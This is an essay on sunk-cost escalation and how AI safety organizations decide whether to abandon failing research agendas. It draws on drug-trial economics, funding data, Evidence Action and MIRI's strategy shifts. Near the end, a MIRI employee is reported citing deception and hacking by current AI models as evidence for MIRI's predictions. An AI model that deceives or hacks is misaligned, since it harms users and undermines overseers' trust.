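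In *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Friedman et al., 2007), people played a computer game in which they paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure. Most players ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging, perhaps because they had no reputation to protect in the game.

In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people earn a lottery ticket by doing a task, then offered to exchange it for a strictly better one. Most accepted, but 23 percent kept the worse ticket. The endowment effect, the tendency to value things more because one owns them, accounted for about a third of these refusals. The rest are consistent with a sunk cost effect.

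### Evidence from drug trials

Drug companies provide some of the best evidence on sunk costs in real organizations. The working paper *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2023) examines more than 10,000 clinical trial projects run by US companies. Drugs go through several phases of trials, and after each phase the company decides whether to continue. Companies also file an expected completion date for each trial, so Guenzel and Liu could calculate the delays, which averaged nearly a year.

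A delay longer by one standard deviation lowered a project's chance of suspension by 4 percentage points, from a base of 28 percent. In a later draft, Guenzel and Liu (2024) report the same fall from a base of 31 percent.

Guenzel and Liu checked whether a delay could be a good sign, for example because the company had spent the extra time finding a better dose. They found no relation between delay and independent measures of a drug's quality, the amount of experimenting with doses, or expected sales. When they isolated delays caused by trial sites becoming busier after the trial began, which a company could hardly have foreseen, they found a similar effect. In trials held abroad, unexpected cost increases from exchange rate movements also made suspension less likely, though the effect was smaller.

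Delay predicted continuation twice as strongly when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the trial phase. This fits self-justification, although the executive's career interests could also explain it. Persisting led the companies to start fewer new projects, especially for other diseases. Patients may have benefited, since delayed projects were more likely to bring drugs to market for diseases with few or no treatments, and the resulting drugs did not cause significantly more harm.

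The 2023 draft excluded projects that had missed their scientific goals, so these companies were deciding whether to continue developing drugs that had passed their latest test, but late. The study is good evidence that unplanned spending makes firms reluctant to stop, but much weaker evidence of how they respond to bad results.

Mergers offer similar evidence. When a buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares, stock market movements after the deal is signed change the final price by chance. Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, used these movements to show that sunk costs influence firms' decisions. Firms that happened to pay more for a business were less likely to sell it later.

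### What applies to a research director

Most of the laboratory studies used students and imaginary money. The meta-analysis found only three samples of progress decisions by non-students who knew economics well. Effects were somewhat smaller outside student samples, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Knowing economics doesn't reliably protect people either, so a director who can define a sunk cost may still be influenced by one. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester, and 33 percent chose the more expensive trip, compared with 36 percent of psychology students who had never taken economics. In another study, about a real estate project, however, trained accountants and MBA students made better decisions than psychology students.

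Direct experience may help more. In a 1990 study by Garland and two colleagues, people familiar with oil exploration showed no sunk cost effect. Each dry well costs money, but it is also evidence that the next one will be dry. A research director with deep knowledge of her field might read failures the same way. But a disappointing interpretability result is more ambiguous than a dry well, because it can mean that the method is wrong, that the team needs more computing power, or that the model was a poor test case.

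The conditions that seem to strengthen escalation are common in AI safety work. A founder who chose an agenda is responsible for it, as Staw's high-responsibility students were for their choices, but the founder's choice has years of work behind it rather than a few minutes. Several years may pass between that choice and the decision whether to continue, and the meta-analysis found larger effects after long gaps. In the drug trial evidence, managers spending real money continued for longer after unplanned delays, and research agendas often take longer than planned.

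Other differences make the comparison less certain. Real stakes give a director a reason to think harder than a student filling in a questionnaire, but they also make failure more painful to admit. Her losses are mostly years of staff time and her own reputation, and nobody knows whether the curve that describes money losses describes these equally well. Most safety institutes also have fewer other projects that could use the money than a drug company does.

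In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failing project affects later escalation differently from having dropped a promising one. A founder may be overcorrecting for her last mistake.

Even so, a director who chose her own agenda is likely to have some bias toward continuing it.

### Self-affirmation as a remedy

If people escalate to protect their self-image, strengthening it by other means might make it easier for them to stop. Psychologists call this self-affirmation. In a typical exercise, someone writes about a value that matters to her, such as friendship or religious faith, before she makes the difficult decision. Admitting a mistake at work then threatens her self-image less.

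In *The Promise and Peril of Self-Affirmation in De-escalation of Commitment*, Niro Sivanathan and colleagues (2008) tested whether self-affirmation reduces escalation. Affirming something unrelated to the failing decision reduced escalation. Affirming the abilities used to make the decision could increase it, since a person reminded of her good judgment has more reason to trust the choice she made with it.

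Well-meaning boards could easily choose the harmful kind of praise. A chair who tries to soften bad news by opening a review with praise for the director's vision in picking the agenda is affirming the judgment under review. Praise for how she treats her staff would be safer.

Even the helpful kind of exercise addresses only self-justification. It gives a director no reason to stop counting old losses or worrying about waste, and it can't correct an inflated estimate of the agenda's chances. Staw's experiment has also replicated unevenly, so it is unclear how much self-justification there is to remove. But the exercise takes a few minutes, so a board could reasonably try it before a review.

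## Money, jobs and skills tied to one agenda

A director can judge her agenda's prospects accurately, feel no urge to defend her original choice, and still continue when she should stop. If the agenda is all her organization does, she may lose both her salary and the team she spent years building by closing it. Economists call it an agency problem when someone who decides on behalf of others has interests that differ from theirs. Showing her more evidence about the agenda's prospects won't help, because she already judges them accurately.

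### The private-benefit model

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, describe the problem for companies that develop drugs. These companies have to test each drug on people in three phases. Phase I is a small trial, mostly of safety. Phase II tests whether the drug works in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III does so in up to several thousand.

After Phase I, continuing is right if

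pX − I ≥ A

Here p is the probability that Phase II succeeds, X is the expected value of the drug if it does, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company can get for the drug if it stops now. But managers also get a private benefit, b, from keeping the project alive. They continue if

pX − I + b ≥ A

Suppose p = 0.10 and, in millions of dollars, X = 100, I = 12, A = 0 and b = 3. The trial costs 12 and returns 10 on average, so the company would lose 2 on average and should stop. The manager also counts b, which makes her total 10 − 12 + 3 = 1, so she continues. She judges the odds correctly, but the shareholders bear the loss.

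In this example, the company should continue only if the chance of success is at least 12 percent, while the manager continues at 9 percent or more. A private benefit of 3 changes the decision only when the chance is between 9 and 12 percent, and she would still drop a hopeless project on her own. If the benefit were 10, she would continue with a 2 percent chance.

In an AI safety organization, X is the agenda's value to the mission, I is the money and staff time the next stage would take, and A is the net value of switching to the fallback. If the fallback were worth 4 in the example, continuing would be 6 worse than switching, and a private benefit of 3 would no longer keep the agenda going. If an organization has never developed a fallback, A is close to zero, so even a modest private benefit can be enough to keep the agenda going.

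Guedj and Scharfstein give three interpretations of b. Managers may have skills that are useful only for this project, they may have skills that are useful only in this company and would lose their value if it closed, or they may be sincerely over-optimistic. A manager with no private benefit who believed that p was 0.13 would calculate 13 − 12 = 1 and continue, as the self-interested manager does, so outsiders who see only the decision can't tell the two apart.

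### Evidence from cancer drugs

Guedj and Scharfstein tested the model on 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies took into Phase I trials between 1990 and 2002. They counted a company as early-stage if its revenue was below $30 million. These companies had no drug on the market and often only one in trials. Mature companies had drugs on sale and others in development, so their senior managers could drop one candidate and advance another.

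| Type of company | Drugs in Phase I | Advanced to Phase II within two years | Of those, advanced to Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45.3%) | 22 (34.9%) |
| Early-stage, all | 96 | 59 (61.4%) | 8 (13.6%) |
| Early-stage, less than $30 million in cash | 55 | 28 (50.9%) | 7 (25.0%) |
| Early-stage, more cash | 41 | 31 (75.6%) | 1 (3.2%) |

Early-stage companies advanced more of their drugs to Phase II, and those drugs did worse there. On average, tumors shrank in 6 percent of patients in their Phase II trials, compared with 12 percent in mature companies' trials. Among trials that began within two years, the gap was 4.4 percentage points and could have been due to chance. It grew to 5.9 points when Guedj and Scharfstein controlled for other differences.

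The cash-rich early-stage companies did worst, with tumors shrinking in only 4 percent of patients. The model can explain this. A company with cash C has to raise only I − C from investors, who will invest if their expected return covers that amount. In the worked example, a company with $1 million would need $11 million from investors, who would refuse because they could expect only $10 million back. A company with $5 million needs only $7 million from them, so it can go ahead and take the loss out of its own cash.

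Guedj and Scharfstein considered whether early-stage companies were rationally taking long shots with bigger payoffs. These companies' drugs were not significantly more novel, and controlling for market size made no difference. Their drugs also sold less, averaging $12.7 million in the first year against $99.7 million for mature companies' drugs, though only seven early-stage companies' drugs reached the market. Most early-stage companies' drugs were developed in partnership with a large drug company, but this did not make managers more selective.

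A rival explanation is that companies learn by doing. The economists Patricia Danzon, Sean Nicholson and Nuno Sousa Pereira had found a similar, weaker pattern and attributed it to large companies running more trials and getting better at them. Inexperience does not easily explain why small companies with more cash did worse than small companies with less. But cash was not distributed at random, because companies tend to raise money when investors are excited about the industry, and managers may be excited at the same time.

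Private benefits don't seem to be the whole explanation. If both types of company had started with equally good drugs, a manager who was too willing to continue would have sent extra bad drugs to Phase II without losing any good ones. Yet 15.8 percent of the mature companies' Phase I drugs reached Phase III within the time limits, compared with only 8.3 percent of the early-stage companies'. Some of that gap may be chance. The small companies may also have had worse drugs, run worse trials, or been unable to afford Phase III, which cost large companies $86 million on average in another study.

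The drug data are therefore good evidence that companies with one project continue it too often, but weaker evidence of why, because either self-interest or honest over-optimism could explain them. Either could also explain Guenzel and Liu's finding that delayed trials were more likely to continue when the same chief executive stayed in charge.

### What changing field costs a researcher

Staff as well as directors can lose from a change of agenda. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hill and colleagues found that the further scientists move from their past work, the less impact their new work has, an effect they called the pivot penalty. They also found support for the idea that scientists' expertise, reputation and professional contacts are worth less in the new field.

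The penalty for changing fields seems to begin early. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied 171,347 PhD applications to a large American public university. More than a third of applicants were trying to enter a different field from that of their last degree. After controlling for grades and other characteristics, they found that the average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 percent. This is about the same effect as a grade average 0.06 points lower. Among students who enrolled, those who had changed field also took longer to graduate and had no more publications or citations than the others.

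These applicants had little reputation to lose, so part of the penalty must come from missing training or from how admissions committees see outsiders. A recommendation letter from someone who had already published in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty. This result was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance between fields, but it was on the two alternative measures.

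By contrast, *Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists' later papers with their earlier ones and reported that those who had changed direction most also improved most in impact. One possible reason is that they moved into fashionable fields where papers get more citations. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of the pivot penalty research, criticized it for not exploring the benefits of pivoting enough and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the result. The research on both sides relies heavily on citations, which matter to a researcher's career but are a poor measure of whether her work makes AI safer.

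The penalty for leaving an agenda probably depends on how different the new work is. A researcher who leaves interpretability for another kind of experiment on language models keeps her programming skills and her knowledge of how models behave. If she moves to policy advocacy, she needs new contacts and a different kind of credibility, and much of what she knows about models' internal workings will be of little use.

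Some of these losses are also losses to the mission. If researchers will be worse at the new work for several years, the fallback is worth less and A should be lower, which is a legitimate reason to persist. Losing status or a senior title is not a legitimate reason, and it belongs in b. Someone defending an agenda can easily present a loss of status as a loss to the mission, so a board should ask people who already do the fallback work how long the staff would need to become useful at it.

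### How concentrated AI safety is

How much an organization stands to lose by stopping depends partly on how many other funders and employers its staff could turn to. AI safety has one very large funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025 and that the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. The funders on Manifund's list gave about $566 million together, so Coefficient's share was around 72 percent. These figures are rough, and some money is counted twice because funders also give to each other.

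Manifund estimates Coefficient's share for 2026 at about 54 percent of $1.85 billion. Much of the change comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, which Manifund expects to give $250 million after giving nothing in 2025. But different funders can rely on the same donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, long financed by the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $63 million of grants in its main 2026 round, and Moskovitz is paying $29 million of that.

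Anthropic probably employs more skilled AI safety researchers than any other organization, though nobody seems to have published a careful estimate. If it does, many people who left a failing agenda elsewhere would find their best job offers there.

Individual organizations have depended even more on a single donor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, did theoretical work on how to build AI whose aims people could rely on. MIRI (2020) listed $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, or 69 percent of the total, in its update for donors, along with $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Redwood Research, a laboratory that opened in 2021, received about $21 million in its early years, nearly all of it from two Open Philanthropy grants of $10 million each. About a third of the total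 paid for an office that other groups shared. The FTX Future Fund also promised Redwood $6.6 million that never arrived.

The director of such an organization has to consider how one funder will react if she drops her agenda. Redwood's experience is encouraging because it moved on from its first projects and kept its main funder. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a recent recommendation of more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. But directors can't count on similar treatment unless the funder tells them in advance.

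An organization with several funders can drop an agenda that one of them favors and still pay its staff, but it can also keep a failing agenda going after one of them has lost faith in it. One example is the safety research organization FAR.AI, whose announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers.

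### Reserves and the freedom to stop

Cash was associated with the worst decisions in the drug data, yet MIRI had secure funding when it stopped its main research program. Its executive director wrote in 2020 that the program, which began in 2017, had "largely failed", meaning that he and a senior colleague no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because donors had already given so much. It was spending slightly more than $7.4 million a year, about $1 million more than the listed donations, so it must have had savings or other income.

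Financial reserves can help an organization continue an agenda or abandon it. They let a manager go on without persuading any outsider, and they also pay the staff in the months between dropping one agenda and finding another. They make abandoning an agenda easier only if the leaders expect to keep their positions afterward. A manager who dropped her company's only drug could have spent the remaining cash on a new one, but her expertise was in the old drug. MIRI's leaders could expect to stay in charge. Most of the research was private, so the donors were presumably backing the people more than the method. The change was harder on some of the staff, who MIRI reported were leaving as it moved away from work that particularly suited them.

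The drug data deserve more weight than the MIRI example because they compare 41 drugs at cash-rich companies with 194 others, while MIRI is a single organization whose decision is known because it announced it. It is also unclear whether MIRI stopped promptly. A year earlier, it had told donors that it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results, and a shortage of money might have forced it to examine the work more critically then.

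A board could try to get the benefit of reserves without the harm by setting aside money that the organization may spend only on closing one program and starting another. In the worked example, this would leave C unchanged for the failing project, so its managers would still have to convince outsiders, but staff would know that stopping would not mean losing next month's salary. Nobody appears to have tested such a fund in AI safety.

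### Several agendas in one organization

Guedj and Scharfstein took their account of mature companies from the economist Jeremy Stein, who argued in 1997 that a head office choosing among several projects makes better investments than the managers of separate single-project companies. To see why, let b′ be the private benefit that the decision-maker would get from the fallback. She continues if

pX − I + b ≥ A + b′

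When the two benefits are equal, they cancel out, and she makes the choice that is best for the mission. This is roughly the position of a research director who oversees interpretability, training methods and policy work and will keep her job whichever of them grows.

This works only if the director isn't tied to any one agenda. If an institute has two agendas and each belongs to a co-founder, the founders will probably protect each other's work. Guedj and Scharfstein acknowledge that much of the research on companies with several divisions finds a similar problem, in which strong divisions prop up weak ones. Single-project companies also have an advantage, because scientists who found their own company keep control of their discovery and more of the reward, so they work harder on it than they might as employees. Similarly, an agenda may fail because nobody cares enough about it to work hard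 on it.

The drug data also provide only weak support for merging small institutes. The mature companies had average revenues of $14 billion, compared with about $11 million for the early-stage ones, so they differed in many ways besides the number of projects.

A dominant funder can do part of a head office's job for a whole field. Coefficient supports many agendas and loses little if one of them closes, so it can move money to a better one, but the people have to find new work themselves. If Coefficient's own staff become attached to an agenda, their mistake affects far more organizations than one director's would.

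Coefficient's current plans may produce more young, well-funded organizations that depend on one idea, the kind that did worst in the drug data. It wants to create organizations quickly and, where it is confident, fund them heavily from the start. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research group. In September 2026 it opened Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Some of the new organizations won't depend on one idea, because they will pursue several agendas.

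Coefficient's reason is that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. This is a strong argument if powerful AI is close, and some overinvestment may be acceptable for the sake of speed. There would be less overinvestment if founders knew from the beginning that their organization would survive the end of its first agenda.

### Paying people to change course

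Transition grants, which support people while they move to new work, raise b′. In the worked example, continuing sets the mission back by 2 and gives the manager a private benefit of 3. A grant worth slightly more than 1 to her, rather than the full 3, is therefore enough to make her stop.

The funder can't tell who would have stopped anyway, so it has to pay them too. If each grant costs $1.1 million and saves $2 million when it changes a decision, the funder breaks even when 55 percent of grants change one. That share can be smaller if the recipients do useful work with the money, as they should if the grant pays for the first year of a better agenda.

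Existing career grants mainly bring newcomers into the field. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that took over Coefficient's career transition funding in September 2026, offers up to $200,000 to people who want to start working full-time on AI safety or biosecurity. Halcyon Futures, which helps new organizations get started, offers up to $500,000 for career transitions. A researcher who has spent six years on an agenda that is now failing also needs money, but she may not meet these programs' criteria because she already works in the field.

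Money may not be enough to get researchers to change topics. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that scientists avoid large changes even when substantial grants are available for the new topic. Their own result about recommendation letters suggests that funders could also introduce a researcher to someone established in the new area who can vouch for her, which is cheaper than offering more money. A funder with grantees in every part of AI safety is well placed to make these introductions.

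Funders can also base renewals on the person instead of the project, so that a researcher who drops her agenda keeps her grant. The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026 with €50 million over three to seven years. The fund says it supports people rather than fixed projects, but it is too new to have results.

Renewing grants to people rather than agendas makes b and b′ nearly equal, which should remove the self-interested reason to persist but not over-optimism. A researcher who believes her agenda has a 13 percent chance of success when the true figure is 10 will continue even if her salary is safe, and an unconditional grant lets her do so without convincing anyone. Hard questions from a funder about the work would help her more than a guaranteed income. Since the drug data can't show how much of b is optimism, nobody knows how much funders would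 gain from offering income security alone.

### How Evidence Action closed No Lean Season

The clearest example of an organization dropping a program with little to lose comes from global poverty work. The nonprofit Evidence Action expands programs that did well in small trials. One of them, No Lean Season, offered poor rural workers in northern Bangladesh a loan of about $20 to travel for work during the hungry months before the harvest. In trials in 2008 and 2014, about 35 percent of households sent someone away to work without the offer, and the offer raised that share by 25 to 40 percentage points. The charity evaluator GiveWell named the program one of its top charities in November 2017.

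That autumn, Evidence Action offered loans to 158,155 households, almost ten times as many as the year before, and ran a large randomized trial alongside. The trial found no significant effect on migration, income or consumption. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* (2018) explains that GiveWell had expected the program to produce 80 percent of the extra migration seen in the most successful version tested in 2014, and now expected 40 percent. This halved the program's estimated cost-effectiveness, and GiveWell removed it from its list of top charities with Evidence Action's agreement.

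No Lean Season still had more than two years of funding. Evidence Action stopped raising money for it in November 2018 and used some of the existing funds to test a revised version in a second large trial. It closed the program in 2019, before the researchers had finished collecting the data. Evidence Action's *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives two reasons: the disappointing trial and the loss of its local partner. Evidence Action had ended that partnership over allegations of bribery, which an independent investigation could not corroborate. Finding a new partner and rebuilding would have taken one to two years.

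In the model's terms, A was high. Apolitical's *scaling what to do when the evidence disappoints* reports that Kanika Bahl, Evidence Action's chief executive, said the organization's other programs were reaching more than 280 million people and that she had asked whether No Lean Season was the best use of its time. Her private benefit from the program was probably small, since she would run the organization either way. Evidence Action also asked the foundations that had funded No Lean Season to let it spend the remaining money on its other programs, so closing the program did not have to mean losing all of that money.

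GiveWell also made it easier to admit failure. It had to withdraw its recommendation, but it praised Evidence Action for risking embarrassment by running the trial and said this openness had increased its confidence in the organization. Directors who read this learn that an honest failure won't ruin their standing with an important funder.

Having other programs did not make the decision automatic. After the failed trial, Evidence Action continued the program and tested it again, which was reasonable while it had a partner and staff in place to do so cheaply. It stopped only after it lost the partner, which made continuing more expensive. Nobody can say whether the trial result alone would have been enough. Evidence Action does seem to make a habit of closing programs. Its *Exited Programs* also describes a nutrition program with an inconclusive evaluation, an HIV education program with ambiguous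 results, and a tutoring program in Kenya that ran short of resources.

Evidence Action may have quit too early. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023), a preliminary paper, analyzes the second trial and finds that the loan offer raised migration by 12 percentage points in the original districts but had no effect in the new ones. It concludes that loan officers concentrated on people who were already planning to travel, because their employer judged them by the number of loans they made. The researchers running the 2017 trial had suspected something similar, and better incentives might have fixed the problem. Evidence Action had other programs to run, though, so the repair may still not have been worth the delay. An AI safety organization that could quit as easily would sometimes close an agenda it could have repaired, and it would have no randomized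 trial to reveal the mistake.

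## Organizational identity: mission or method

Evidence Action could close No Lean Season, its migration loan program, without losing its identity because it ran many other programs. An institute founded to do interpretability would find it harder to drop interpretability, because even if every salary were safe, its staff would no longer know how to describe the place they work.

In a 1985 paper, the management scholars Stuart Albert and David Whetten defined an organization's identity as its central, enduring and distinctive features. Losing a central feature would make an organization a different kind of organization. An enduring feature connects it to its past, and a distinctive one sets it apart from its peers.

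An organization's identity can influence whether it abandons a method, and what it does instead, for reasons unrelated to whether the method works. Suppose the staff of an institute think of it as the place that takes AI models apart to see how they work. Because this work is an enduring part of the institute's identity, leaders who have given the same talk about it for eight years would seem to be disowning themselves if they ended it. If the best fallback is policy work that five larger groups already do, adopting it would make the institute an ordinary small policy group. Members who want it to stay distinctive may therefore prefer a worse fallback that nobody else is trying, even if they accept that the old method has failed.

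### How a method becomes an identity

An organization often picks its first method for practical reasons, such as what its founders know how to do. That method then shapes hiring. An interpretability institute advertises for people who enjoy studying models' internal workings, and people who doubt the value of this work don't apply. The new staff then judge later applicants by their skill at this work. After a few years, the organization employs almost no one who could argue for a different method.

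In an organization staffed by interpretability researchers, routines develop around their work. The weekly meeting covers new findings about model internals, the software supports experiments on them, and managers promote people who do this research well. If someone proposes policy work, no regular meeting covers it and no colleague is qualified to assess it, so the proposal can be forgotten without anyone rejecting it.

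Outsiders also come to rely on the method. Funders classify the institute under interpretability, students apply because of it, and journalists call when they need an interpretability expert. By then, changing the method means changing colleagues, daily work and audience, which feels like a change of identity. Even a team inside a large company can feel this, as when Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers asked whether their new work was still interpretability.

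In *Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of "The Digital Photography Company"*, Mary Tripsas (2009) studied a firm that sold memory cards for digital cameras and that insiders and outsiders alike saw as a digital photography company. The same kind of memory could also be used in USB drives, which hold any sort of file, not just photographs. Tripsas calls such technologies "identity-challenging" because they depart from what people expect of an organization with that identity. She found that the firm's identity led staff to notice and interpret developments in ways that fitted their picture of the firm. Changing the identity deliberately was hard because it had become tied to the firm's routines and outsiders' beliefs.

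*Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) uses Polaroid's response to digital imaging to study how managers' beliefs affect an organization's ability to adapt. Polaroid was the leader in instant photography. Davies, in *Technology & Strategy*, a set of MIT lecture slides on the study, reports that the company's sales grew 23 percent a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. Its managers compared cameras to razors and film to blades, and the money came from film, which digital cameras do not use. Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind* describes how senior managers overruled the digital imaging group, which then had to work on a digital X-ray machine that failed. Polaroid declared bankruptcy in 2001.

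Polaroid is better evidence about shared beliefs than about identity, since its managers could have been wrong about film without being attached to it. Business cases like these are also easy to oversimplify in hindsight. Most accounts of Kodak, another film company that failed in the digital era, blame inertia, but *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) finds that the company explored digital technology for decades and failed anyway. *Escaping the Identity Trap*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that identity can be the main limit on an organization's ability to adapt, and that explanations based on sunk costs, routines or office politics miss this. But these causes usually occur together and are hard to separate in a study of one company.

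The organizational theorist Karl Weick described a more extreme reluctance to change in his 1996 essay *Drop Your Tools*. Wildfires at Mann Gulch, Montana, in 1949 and South Canyon, Colorado, in 1994 killed 27 firefighters. By Weick's account, they died within sight of safe ground after failing to drop the heavy tools that slowed them down. Some of his ten possible explanations are mundane, such as that a firefighter may not have heard the order to drop his tools or may not have trusted the person who gave it. Another is that tools are part of a firefighter's identity.

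Weick also thought that people hold on to familiar tools when they have no practice with the alternative. At Mann Gulch the foreman, Wagner Dodge, burned off a patch of grass ahead of the main fire and lay down in the ashes. He called to his men to join him, but none had seen this done before, and they ran on. Dodge and only two of the men who ran survived. Nobody can ask the men who died which explanation was right, so the fires illustrate the idea without testing it. They do suggest that an organization should practice a fallback before it needs one.

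### How MIRI changed its methods

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed its main line of work at least five times. Its 2024 strategy update describes most of these changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem.

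From about 2006 to 2012, the institute mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk and clear reasoning. Yudkowsky's blog posts from this period led to the site LessWrong, and the institute co-founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and concentrated on agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, including about itself.

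The next change came in 2017. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that staff now thought artificial general intelligence somewhat more likely to arrive before 2035. One reason was AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human Go players without a new conceptual breakthrough. A shorter timeline changed which research could be useful in time, so MIRI began a more engineering-heavy program alongside its mathematical research. It kept this work private, partly to avoid helping others build powerful AI sooner. The leaders hoped to find new foundations for AI that people could align, ones that did not rely on gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks.

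In December 2020, MIRI said this program had "largely failed". Part of the reason for stopping was that Nate Soares, then its executive director, thought the field had limited time before powerful AI arrived. In his view, a team moving too slowly would do better to give up and start something with a real chance. MIRI did not know whether the fault lay in its own execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Soares and others still had some hope for the theory, but trying to rescue it would take time away from the search for better plans. The decision therefore depended on his forecast as well as the results, and with several more decades, the same results might have justified continuing.

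Some of the researchers left MIRI, some tried to rescue the program, and some moved to different experiments. After the failure, the leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals they had seen and expected that their next directions would not resemble those popular elsewhere.

MIRI then spent about two years without a main strategy. It looked for new plans, supported some of its older research on a smaller scale, debated with other researchers and wrote up its views. In 2023 it made policy and communications its priorities. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the release of ChatGPT had made the public and policymakers more willing to discuss extinction. They still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan they knew of.

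In the 2024 update, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, also described how the organization wanted to think of itself, citing Paul Graham's advice to "keep your identity small". Graham, an investor, had argued in an essay that people think badly about anything that has become part of their identity. If a belief or strategy that people associated with MIRI turned out to be wrong, Bourgon wrote, "we should just ditch the failed belief/strategy and move on."

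Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research program, dissented in a footnote to the same update. She agreed that communications and policy work could help in the short term, but thought MIRI's longer-run advantage lay in research. She wanted technical work that could support safety standards, and expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. MIRI soon began setting up a team for technical research on AI governance, with Thiergart as one of its first two members (Stewart, 2024, *April 2024 Newsletter*). The team met part of her objection, though it is unclear whether her dissent influenced its creation.

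The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored it, no longer expected its work to produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered redirecting the team or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but concluded that parting was best. One commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the researchers he decided they would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than staying in an organization that had lost hope in their work.

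MIRI now campaigns to stop the technology that its founders wanted to speed up. Its website calls for a halt to AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book about the danger, and MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement to prevent superintelligence. MIRI (2025) told donors at the end of that year that it still supported a small amount of alignment research. Its recent updates include a new channel for AI news and analysis and a memo collecting Chinese statements in favor of international cooperation on AI.

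### What stayed the same

Bourgon's update says that MIRI's goal has always been to make the long-term future go well, with a focus on getting safely through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The earliest records give a narrower goal. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose stated on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Building such a system is a method, and MIRI has since abandoned it. The founders may well have cared about the long-term future all along, but an organization can nearly always describe its mission broadly enough to cover everything it has done. It is therefore more useful to look at what the mission statement said before each change.

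Yudkowsky has been at MIRI from the start, and Soares has helped to lead it through the last two changes of method. Their view that alignment is extremely hard has also lasted. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares, now MIRI's president, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. By MIRI's own account, its view of the difficulty of alignment is part of its identity. Bourgon described the organization as a group of people who care about the future and share "a loose set of intuitions" about the challenges of smarter-than-human AI. That identity commits MIRI to less than one built on a single kind of mathematics would, but to more than the mission alone.

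Clara Collier, reviewing the 2025 book in *Asterisk* magazine, argued that these beliefs had changed too little. In a passage quoted by a commenter on MIRI's appeal to donors, she wrote that today's AI systems are completely different from those Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, yet "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed." A MIRI employee replied that the type of system had never been central to the argument, which concerned how powerful a system was and how precisely its makers could set its goals. The employee added that modern training methods, which grow a system instead of designing it, made those goals harder to set precisely.

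If the employee is right, MIRI had no reason to change its conclusion when the technology changed. But a belief that doesn't depend on the type of system is also harder to disprove with new technology. The employee counted deception and hacking by current models as support for MIRI's predictions, so fewer such incidents in more capable models ought to count against those predictions. MIRI has not had to respond to evidence that alignment is easier than its leaders thought. All its recent changes followed from greater pessimism, which fit what its members already believed.

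MIRI has also kept its preference for unusual work. In 2020 its leaders expected their next approach to differ from popular ones, and in 2025 the employee said it leaned toward things "no one else is trying". This can be sensible for a small organization, since its money does more where others aren't spending. It also matches Albert and Whetten's criterion of distinctiveness, and outsiders can't tell how much of the preference comes from strategy and how much from identity.

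### Whether a mission makes it easier to switch

If members identify with a goal, a failed method is only a poor means to it, and they can drop the method without changing how they see the organization. MIRI seems to fit this account, since it publicly admitted failure, gave up research it was known for, and survived. But one case cannot establish the claim, and MIRI had other advantages. When policy and communications became the priority, Soares moved from chief executive to president and Bourgon from chief operating officer to chief executive, so neither lost a senior position. MIRI also had money in reserve. Evidence Action had the same advantages and a mission that also allows for many methods, so its case doesn't help separate the effect of the mission from the effect of those advantages.

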